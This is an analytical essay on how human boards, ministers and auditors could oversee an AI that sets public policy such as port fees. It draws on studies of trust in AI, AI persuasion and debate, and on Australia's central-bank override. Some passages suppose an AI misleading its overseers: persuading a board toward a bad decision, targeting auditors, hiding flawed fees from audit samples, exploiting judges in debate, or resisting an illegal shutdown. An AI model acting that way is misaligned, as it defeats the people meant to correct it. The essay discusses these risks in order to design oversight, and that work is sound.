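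A human board can ignore an AI's advice without judging it well. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discussed 207 reports, some of them with a risk score. The caseworkers tended to discount scores that differed from their own view, often because they thought the algorithm relied too much on a family's past. Only twice did they change a decision because of a high score. A board with these habits would be hard to mislead, but it would also learn little from an AI that was right.

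### Good advisers and their rare mistakes

Medicine provides a harder test because researchers can compare what doctors do with what experts consider correct. In 16 Kenyan clinics, a language model commented on clinicians' notes, and a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, almost all of the model's advice followed local guidelines, but 115 records contained a harmful recommendation. In 67 of these records (58%), the clinicians copied the harmful recommendation into their final notes. The model also helped remove a risk from the clinicians' first notes in 118 cases, so the clinics may still have been better off with it.

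Experience offers some protection against an AI's mistakes, though not much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

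The radiologists were already too trusting after ten correct suggestions. A board that had watched an AI set 2,500 port fees without a serious error would have much more reason to trust it. People also tend to defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. If this holds for policy, a board would be most likely to follow the AI on the questions where it was least able to catch the AI's mistakes.

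### When the weaker partner decides

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI together do better than either alone, as they might even if a board often misses errors. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individual results vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

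When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as a board with a veto would.

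Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The pattern does match the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

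People may gain little from a stronger adviser. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with a language model scored 76% on written cases and those without one scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that later research suggests doctors benefit more if they receive training or if the system is part of a collaborative workflow.

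These findings are evidence against having a board review routine decisions by a reliable AI, because its corrections would probably make the average decision worse. They are much weaker evidence about rare disasters, the main reason for having a veto, because the experiments mostly measured average performance. In practice, it may also be unclear beforehand whether the board or the AI is better at a new kind of decision.

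The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that divided the work in advance. But the finding suggests a better use of a board than correcting forecasts. Its members could decide how much of a harbour's cost shippers should pay, and the AI could work out which fees would achieve that.

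### From briefing to decision

Suppose a board meets for four hours a month and must approve all 250 port fees an AI proposes in a year. The board has about eleven and a half minutes for each fee. Nobody can read the shipping data in that time, so members rely on a one-page summary from the AI, which chooses the forecasts, alternatives and risks to mention. A member can approve a fee without giving reasons, but to reject one has to say what is wrong with it and perhaps suggest another. Before long, the AI would have most of the real authority over the fees.

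An opinion piece, FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, says such a reviewer may lack information, expertise, time or support from the institution. Time would be the easiest of these to provide. If the board examined only 25 fees a year, it could spend almost two hours on each. But if five of the 250 contained a serious error, a random sample of 25 would have only a 41% chance of including any of them, and members would still have to notice the error. If the AI chose the sample, it could leave out all five.

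A board needs information that the AI has not selected, which is harder to provide. The port authority could publish waiting times that it measures itself, shipping companies could complain directly to the board, and the board's own staff could open the original records, as the screeners in Allegheny County did. These sources would reveal a queue of ships, but they would be less useful if the AI's argument depended on a forecast that nobody else could make.

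Periodic meetings are also poorly suited to overseeing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and can take many steps between meetings. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check such systems only periodically lack the tools to intervene when they need to. A board that met monthly to oversee an agent buying vaccines might learn about a bad contract only after the agent had signed it.

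### An adviser who argues better than experts

The AI could also persuade the board to agree with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people with strong reasons to win an argument. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

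The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI moved it.

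| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and conversations with the AI raised it by 21.

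The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

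When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. But if a board voted on the day of the briefing, its decision would be in force long before members changed their minds. Members would also hear from the AI again at the next meeting.

Board members may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants. They would know more about the subject, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among better-informed people. Board members could also discuss the AI's arguments with each other and with their staff, which the participants could not do. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas a board would presumably tell its adviser to inform. But a system with the wrong goal might try to persuade anyway, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors as possible targets.

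The experiment with shorter messages suggests a partial remedy. A board could limit the AI to a two-page briefing, receive it several days before the vote, and have its staff check each factual claim. The board would lose some useful detail, and the AI would remain a very good advocate, since even under these limits it was as persuasive as the best human group.

### Debate between AIs

A board that cannot find the flaw in an AI's argument could ask another AI to look for it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs defend different answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent. In the port example, one AI would argue for the new fee and the other would argue that it will drive ships to a neighbouring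 country.

In the most recent experiment with human judges, debate raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). On related topics the rise was smaller, from 51% to 58%, and could easily be due to chance. AI judges weaker than the debaters had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may also be due to chance.

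Debate therefore helped people considerably, but they were still wrong 42% of the time. A board that did no better on port fees would exceed the one-third error rate at which its veto stops being useful in the earlier example. Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's prejudices, which researchers call *judge hacking*. The persuasion experiments make this a serious worry, because people who cannot tell true claims from false ones may reward whichever AI makes more claims. If both debaters overlook the same fact, the judge will probably never hear of it.

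### AI reviewers, tests and stated reasoning

A board could also give an independent AI a narrower job, such as checking calculations, finding claims that their sources do not support, or listing options that the summary left out. For their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI from a different family of models review a random sample of the work at each stage, and its judgements largely agreed with the original ones. But they warn that agreement does not prove accuracy, since models from different families may make similar errors. In Rost's terms, the two checks could fail together. The board should therefore also test how often the reviewer catches mistakes that people have planted.

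Officials could test the board by slipping ten deliberately bad fees in among the AI's proposals and counting how many the board approved. The experiment with radiologists was a test of this kind, and even the most experienced failed it more often than not. If a board did as badly, Green would say the government had no grounds to rely on it. A board that expected such tests would probably also read more carefully.

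Testing the AI on old cases is harder. The model that outscored physicians in the 2024 trial was tested on written cases with an agreed marking scheme. A government could ask an AI to forecast the effects of past tax changes and compare its answers with what happened. But the AI may have read about the outcomes in its training data, so a good result might show memory rather than skill. Major policies also have few past cases, and nobody knows what would have happened if a government had chosen differently.

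A board or its staff could also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. This might reveal that a model recommended a fee because it favoured one shipping company. But AI developers report that this text has become a less dependable guide to a model's reasons.

Explanations written for the user have also had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI helped people more when it explained its answers, though this was only a correlation. *From model failure to system harm* describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered the accuracy of their diagnoses by 11 percentage points, and visual explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. A good explanation may help people follow correct advice without helping them notice errors.

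### What a board can check

A board can check an AI by its results if they arrive soon, occur often, and are reported by someone other than the AI, as with port fees, traffic-light timing and short-term forecasts of tax revenue. Board members can see that ships are queuing without following the AI's calculations. They can also check some answers directly. An AI might need to search millions of timetables to find one that needs one fewer ferry, but a clerk can confirm in an afternoon that the timetable never requires a boat to be in two places at once. Green's claim that checking is harder than doing holds for many predictions, but not for tasks like this.

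When results come late or are hard to measure, a board has to look at how the AI reached its decision. This applies to thresholds for testing dangerous AI models, the quality of bids for a hospital, and most bank supervision. Staff can check whether the AI used all the evidence, treated similar cases alike and answered objections. They can also change one fact and see whether the recommendation changes as it should. These checks catch carelessness and some favouritism, but they are weaker against a capable system that has built a convincing case for a bad decision. The persuasion experiments suggest that board members would often believe such a case.

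A human board can judge questions of value as well as a more capable AI can. For example, if its members have honest estimates of the jobs and the damage involved, they can decide how many jobs a wilderness is worth. They may still lack the legitimacy to decide this for everyone else.

A board cannot check some decisions at all, at least with present methods. If an AI proposed an irreversible plan to cool the climate, based on a model that nobody else could follow, the board would have no earlier results to look at and no reliable way to judge the reasoning. Nor could it check how the AI would act in a crisis unlike any before, or once nobody could correct it. Debate and AI reviewers might expose an obvious flaw in the climate plan, but if they found none, the board would not know whether the plan was sound or the flaw was too hard to find. The board could still refuse the plan, or approve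 only a trial small enough to undo, without understanding the AI's model.

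## How powers to override and audit could be divided

A board that refused the plan to cool the climate could also write a different plan and order the AI to carry it out. That would be much riskier, because stopping a decision usually leaves things as they were, while replacing it gives someone a new way to govern. A government can therefore give the power to stop decisions and the power to replace them to different people.

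### Eight powers

The table shows one possible division for an AI governing body with a limited mandate, such as setting port fees.

| Power | Who might hold it | When they could use it | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Public auditor, with access for the board and courts | At any time, without notice | Searching the records for opponents' secrets |
| Demand reasons | Board, courts, people affected | After a decision or complaint | Sending thousands of requests to cause delay |
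| Suspend | A few board members, or a court | Signs of serious error or tampering | Delaying a decision until it no longer matters |
| Veto | Majority of the board | After a review of the suspended decision | Refusing every option except a favoured one |
| Substitute a decision | Elected minister, in public | When the minister and the AI's board cannot agree | Helping allies, or voters before an election |
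| Change the mandate | Legislature | By ordinary law, for future decisions | Writing vague goals that officials can reinterpret |
| Replace or shut down | Legislature, with the developer carrying it out | Errors serious enough to meet a standard set in advance | Installing a more obedient system |
| Renew | Legislature, advised by a citizens' panel | On a fixed date | Threatening to end the mandate to influence decisions |

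Governments can share the power to audit more widely than any other, because an audit changes no decisions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that American agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. It also proposes giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine AI in national security, and using software to automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee. Forethought thinks AIs could be much easier to audit than officials, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AIs can search. This advantage is smaller if an AI's written reasoning does not match its real reasons. The logs would also contain a lot of information about citizens, so somebody would have to log and check the auditor's searches.

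Requiring the AI to explain its decisions gives a shipowner something to dispute in court, which an audit report may not. Judges already have ways to test an agency's explanation without knowing the right answer. But the AI could produce 10,000 explanations in an afternoon, more than any court could read.

Suspension should end automatically, perhaps after two weeks, unless a majority extends it. The old fee would apply in the meantime. Albania's Constitutional Court requires that authorities be able to suspend a system whose data someone may have manipulated, but a government also needs to decide how decisions will be made during the suspension. If suspending software that screens tenders for fraud lets officials go back to choosing winners by hand, a corrupt official has a good reason to suspend it.

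Officials can replace an AI to change its decisions without admitting it. A minister who is not allowed to lower a port fee could order a new system that sets lower fees. The mandate should therefore require a new system to pass the same tests as the old one, and somebody other than the minister should run them. At renewal, a citizens' panel chosen by lot would be hard to bribe in advance because nobody would know its members. But they would have only a few days to learn the subject, so they would be better at judging whether the fees seem fair than whether the forecasts are sound.

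### A judge who can only say no

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. Yudkowsky proposed one of the narrowest possible overrides for this AI, a last judge who could look at the outcome and veto it but not edit it.

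The limit on editing follows from Yudkowsky's view that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If a judge could change one detail after another, the outcome would gradually become what the judge wanted. A judge who can only refuse has much less influence, though still a great deal if the choice is between the AI's future and no AI at all.

Besides relying on the judge, Yudkowsky wanted the AI itself to look for mistakes, including things people would come to regret, and to shut down in an orderly way if it found that humanity would not want it to run. But an AI that had misunderstood what people want could also misjudge what they would regret. A human veto is useful because it does not depend on the AI's estimate.

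The judge still has to recognise a bad outcome. *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* argues that nobody has a reliable way to tell a good goal for an AI from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction. Working out what the AI should aim for is therefore just as urgent with a judge as without one. This is a strong objection to treating the judge as the main safeguard, but a weaker objection to having one, since a judge who notices only obvious disasters may still stop some.

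Yudkowsky's judge would rule on a single outcome, whereas a board would see proposals every month. With unlimited vetoes, the board could reject proposals until it got the one it wanted. Suppose the AI proposes a fee of €120 and the board refuses it, then refuses €115 and €110, and finally accepts the €100 that a shipping company had asked for. The board has set the fee without having the legal power to do so. One remedy is to send a fee to parliament after the second veto, along with the rejected proposals.

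### The Australian treasurer's override

Australia has given its elected government a stronger power over the central bank, but a politically costly one. Under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act, the government can impose its own policy. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (1959), in the version in force on 1 March 2025, the procedure is as follows:

1. The treasurer and the relevant board of the bank try to reach agreement.
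2. If they fail, the board immediately gives the treasurer a written statement on the dispute.
3. The treasurer may recommend a policy to the governor-general, who can impose it by an order made on the advice of the Federal Executive Council, in practice the government's ministers.
4. The treasurer tells the board what the policy is and that the government accepts responsibility for it.
5. The board carries out the policy.
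6. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer gives both houses of Parliament the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement.

Parliament does not have to approve the order. It may not see the documents for months, because it does not sit every week. Parliament can question the treasurer, but the policy will already be in effect.

The Act also makes it hard for the government to change interest rates by dismissing board members. The treasurer can remove the outside members of the monetary policy board only on limited grounds, such as misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy or missing too many meetings. A government that wants lower rates has to order them openly or wait for members' terms to end.

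No Australian government has used the power, although some politicians have threatened to. Morris (2025) reports in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* that Paul Keating once threatened to override the bank to make it raise interest rates, and found the threat effective. In 1982, John Howard wanted the bank to release money that commercial banks could lend only to home buyers. The departing governor warned that a formal request would start a "civil war" between the bank and the government, but Howard made the request anyway.

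In 2023, an official review recommended abolishing the override. The reviewers feared that a future government might abandon the convention of not using it, or threaten to use it to influence the bank. The Labor government introduced a bill to remove it that November. The *Australian Greens' Dissenting Report* defended the override as "an essential democratic safeguard" for mortgage holders and renters. The conservative opposition and former leaders of the bank also opposed the change.

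Treasurer Jim Chalmers offered a compromise in August 2024 that would have limited the override to emergencies. Parliament passed the rest of the reforms in November 2024 and kept the override. InDaily Queensland's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) called it an emergency power, but the Act in force in March 2025 did not limit it to emergencies.

Morris defends the override because setting interest rates involves large choices about who gains and who loses. Higher rates can hold down inflation but put people out of work, and under Tucker's conditions an unelected body should not make such choices. Morris also thinks the threat of an override is useful because it leads the bank and the treasurer to talk before a dispute becomes public. The reviewers saw the threat as political pressure. Both may be right, since private conversations can improve a decision or corrupt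 it, and the public cannot tell which happened because Section 11 makes only the formal use of the power public.

The power to override can also raise inflation without being used, as in the earlier example of a central banker whom the government might overrule. This effect is probably small in Australia as long as people believe that the government won't use the power. That belief came under pressure in November 2026, when the bank voted six to three to raise its main interest rate to 4.85%, an 18-year high, according to The Straits Times' *Australian central bank chief signals pause after split decision on latest* (2026). The Australia Institute, a think tank, then called on the government to overrule the bank to prevent a recession. *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*, published by the institute's own news outlet, The Point, confirmed that no government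 had ever overruled the bank.

The same procedure could let a minister overrule an AI that set port fees. The minister would have to try to reach agreement with the AI, take responsibility for overruling it and publish the case for both sides. This process would suit a dispute over policy, such as how much large ships should pay, but would be far too slow for individual decisions if the AI made hundreds a day. A central bank's objections can embarrass a treasurer, but an AI that argues better than elite debaters might win almost every dispute, even when it was wrong. Its written statement would therefore need the same limits as its briefings to a board.

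### How many votes it should take to stop a decision

The number of votes a board needs to stop a decision can matter as much as who sits on it. Suppose seven members review an AI's decisions. Each flags a bad decision with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If a member flags a decision with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of the seven do so is

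*P(at least k) = Σ C(7, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁷⁻ⁱ*, summed from *i* = *k* to 7,

where *C(7, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of seven. For a single vote, it is easier to calculate the chance that nobody objects. All seven miss a bad decision with probability 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%, and all seven accept a good one with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

| Votes needed | Bad decisions caught | Good decisions stopped |
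|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 52% |
| 2 | 98% | 15% |
| 3 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 71% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.02% |

If five of the 250 port fees in a year are bad, a one-vote rule almost always catches all five but stops about 128 good ones. Requiring three votes catches four or five of the bad fees and stops about six good ones. Requiring four votes, a simple majority, stops fewer than one good fee a year on average but misses between one and two bad ones.

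The best number of votes to require for stopping a decision depends on how much harm stopping it does. Suppose the country loses 20 when a bad fee takes effect, 10 when a good one is permanently refused, and 0.1 when a good one is delayed for two weeks. If a suspension leads to a thorough review that always finds the right answer, requiring two votes is best, with an expected loss of about 5.6 a year, compared with 12.9 for one vote and 10.3 for three. If the vote is a final veto, requiring two votes would lead to an expected loss of about 369 a year, because the board would refuse so many good fees. Requiring four votes is then best, with an expected loss of about 36 a year.

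Replacing the AI's decision with the board's own should require more agreement than vetoing it. After a veto, the old fee stays in force, and its effects are known. A fee the board invents could be worse than both the old one and the AI's. Four members may also agree that €120 is too high while two of them want €60 and the other two want €110. The board could require five votes for a substitute, or leave substitution to an elected minister.

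### When members share the same information

The figures in the table hold only if members make mistakes independently. If everyone reads the same summary by the AI, one misleading paragraph can deceive them all. Suppose the summary hides the flaw in 40% of bad decisions. Each member flags those decisions 10% of the time, the same rate as for good ones, and flags the other bad decisions 93% of the time. Each still flags 60% of bad decisions overall, so a test of individual members would show no change.

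| Votes needed | Caught if members err independently | Caught if they rely on the same summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 3 | 90% | 61% |
| 4 | 71% | 60% |

With a four-vote rule, the seven members together now catch about as many bad decisions as one member would alone. Adding more members who read the same summary would hardly help.

Shared information can also produce false alarms, which a majority rule does little to prevent. Suppose a false news story convinces all seven members to object to the same 5% of good decisions, while each member still objects to 10% overall. A four-vote rule then stops about 5% of good decisions, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent.

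One member with separate information can help a lot, but only if few votes are needed. Suppose the member's own staff collect data at the harbour, so she still has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw that the summary hides. With a one-vote rule, the board catches 79% of those hidden flaws, up from 52%. With a three-vote rule, it catches only about 7%, because she has to convince colleagues who have seen nothing wrong. This is another reason to let a small minority suspend a decision while the others examine the minority's evidence. Members should also record their views before discussing them, because otherwise they could all rely on the first confident speaker.

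### Legal power and technical control

A vote to suspend an AI works only if someone can carry it out. Much of the practical power over a model belongs to whoever controls its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or retrain it. Developers can also change a model's behaviour through updates, or cut off access to it, as OpenAI did with Victor Miller's chatbot.

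A government could demand its own copy of the model's weights and run it on public computers. The developer could no longer end the service, but officials might secretly retrain the model, and thieves would have another place to steal it from. A developer that can install updates alone can effectively rewrite the AI's mandate, but requiring parliament to approve each update may leave a dangerous security flaw open for weeks.

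The port authority, the developer and the auditor could each hold one of three digital keys, with any two needed to install an update. The auditor would also store a fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in them. A court could then check whether the model that set a fee was the one the authorities had approved. The fingerprint would have to cover the AI's standing instructions too, because a new instruction can change its decisions without changing its weights. The fingerprint would show that something had changed but not whether the change was harmful, so the auditor would also run the same several hundred test cases before and after each update.

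Developers may sometimes use their control to restrain a government. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) describes how Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, resisted the American government's use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense then classified the company as a supply chain risk. A company that refuses a government's request may therefore face serious consequences. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so a company may also never learn what the government is doing.

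A developer is an odd body to hold the power to restrain a government, even when it uses that power well, because shareholders, not citizens, can replace its directors. A developer could keep the right to refuse certain uses, published in the contract, without having any say over individual policies.

### Who checks the board

Governments have little experience with boards that oversee an AI in office, but technology companies have tried several ways to let outsiders restrain them. Meta's Oversight Board is probably the closest model for a board that reviews individual decisions. It can overturn Meta's decisions about particular posts, and Meta has to comply. For example, Meta removed a video that Taiwanese authorities had posted to warn people about scams, then restored it after the board overruled the removal.

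The board's wider recommendations are not binding, although it publishes an assessment of how Meta responds to them. The Just Security article, written by one of the board's founding members, criticises Meta's retreat from moderating content. The board could not stop that retreat by deciding individual cases. An AI's board would be similarly limited if it could veto a port fee while someone else rewrote the goal behind the fee.

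Meta chose many of the board's first members and is still the only funder of the trust that pays for it. The founding member says this has not compromised the board's independence, but wants an industry-wide fund to reduce the risk. The board now recruits its own members, and the article recommends this for other oversight bodies. This protects a board from the company but raises Dahl's question about guardians who choose their successors. If a board chose people who shared its mistakes, nobody outside could correct it. An AI's board would do better if several bodies, such as parliament, the courts and local governments, appointed its members, and if the members' terms ended at different times.

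Some company boards had even less power. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) describes an advisory council that Google closed one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned because the company had announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Public resignations can embarrass a company, but members who have resigned cannot use that pressure again.

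OpenAI's board had much more formal power. In November 2023, it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without people who wanted him back.

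They had also given the public very little explanation. A fuller explanation might not have saved their decision, but without one, employees and investors had little reason to support it. A board overseeing an AI could face similar pressure if it suspended a system that every ministry needed within days. The board would need to have a replacement ready and to publish reasons that outsiders could check, much as section 11 requires of an Australian treasurer.

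Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some, and eventually a majority, of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they can in principle put safety before profit. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. This is a check on trustees who misuse their power, but it also allows investors to weaken a trust that may need to resist them. The trust's power is also indirect, since it chooses directors but does not run the company.

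According to the Just Security article, Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026 not to train or release models until adequate safety measures were in place. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition between governments could put similar pressure on a board to drop its own rules, which are easier to withdraw than laws.

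People who want to influence an AI's decisions may also try to capture its board, by offering members jobs, controlling what they read or appointing friends. How many members they need depends on the voting rule. If *k* of seven votes can stop a decision, controlling *k* members is enough to stop any decision, and controlling 8 − *k* is enough to prevent any from being stopped. With a one-vote rule, a shipping company needs one member to block every fee and all seven to protect a bad fee. With a four-vote rule, it needs four for either purpose.

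A low threshold therefore protects well against a cover-up but poorly against obstruction. Limiting how often each member can suspend decisions and publishing who voted for each suspension would both reduce obstruction. Members should also have their own budget and staff, and be barred from working for the AI's supplier for several years after they leave. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. For an AI's board, this would be useful only if staff could report problems with the board to somebody else.

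### An override in the wrong hands

A perfectly corrigible AI could be extremely useful to someone planning a coup. Forethought warns that "a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic". Such an AI would remove the protection Shulman described, that soldiers may refuse to take part. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

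The powers to substitute decisions and install updates are the most dangerous in this respect. Suppose one AI pays civil servants, grants building permits and schedules police patrols. A group that could edit its instructions might stop paying opposition-run cities, cancel permits for rallies and move the police away from parliament before most officials knew anything had changed. A mandate limited to a port carries much less risk, which is another argument against letting successful mandates grow and merge.

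Forethought suggests requiring more than one person to authorise certain uses of autonomous weapons, limiting how much force any individual can command, and restricting where the weapons work. Civilian systems could have similar limits, such as requiring a second approval from another branch of government to change more than a few payments at once. Such rules would also slow down a government with good intentions. Forethought acknowledges this and prefers safeguards that do not make AI much less useful, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

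The power to stop an AI is safer, but a small group could misuse that too. For example, it might want to shut down a system that registers voters or detects fraud in public contracts. If such a system is shut down, the law could require its work to continue under the supervision of a court or another independent body.

Dividing powers also fails if only one branch of government can use them. Forethought worries that legislatures often lack access to sensitive systems and the expertise to understand them. A parliament with six people to read two million pages of an AI's logs has the formal authority to audit it but little practical ability to do so. Forethought therefore wants legislatures and courts to employ technical experts and use AI themselves, preferably from a different supplier than the government's, because the same hidden fault could otherwise affect both.

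### An AI that follows the law

Another safeguard would be to make the AI itself a *law-following AI*, which obeys the law and refuses instructions that would break it. Forethought supports training government systems this way but leaves open which laws the AI must follow, how it should judge whether an action is probably illegal, and where the law should require such an AI. A more modest version would refuse only to help undermine the constitutional order.

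The Australian override shows how this might work. If a treasurer privately told an AI central bank to cut interest rates, the AI should refuse, because the Act does not allow this. If the treasurer instead tried to reach agreement and then presented an order from the governor-general, the AI should comply, even if it considered the cut a mistake. The AI can then base its decision on whether the formal procedure was followed, rather than on whether it agrees with the policy.

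Even this relatively clear law is hard to interpret in places. Since 2025, the Act has said that members of the monetary policy board are "not subject to direction from anyone", including the government, while section 11 lets the government impose a policy. Members' independence is subject to the rest of the Act, so the override takes priority. But Morris notes that the new wording is in tension with the rules on consulting and agreeing with the treasurer. An AI that resolved such tensions itself would be doing a court's job, and its interpretation would apply in every office that used it. When the law is unclear, the AI should ask a court and, in the meantime, choose the action that is easiest to undo.

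Obeying the law and accepting correction can also conflict. If a small group illegally ordered the AI to shut down, an AI that strictly followed the law might resist, and one that had misunderstood the law might resist a legal order. To reduce this risk, the AI could refuse illegal orders to act but never resist being switched off, even illegally. Plotters could then shut down the AI but not use it. People would still have to punish the illegal shutdown and restore the system, but this is safer than relying on an AI to decide when it may fight back.

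A law-following AI offers little protection against a group that can change the law. A government that controlled parliament and the courts could legalise almost anything and then order the AI to enforce it. The AI could refuse changes that violated the constitution, but someone would have to decide beforehand which parts it should defend, and against whom. Its training would also protect people only until someone retrained it, so control over updates would still matter even if the AI was honest and law-abiding.
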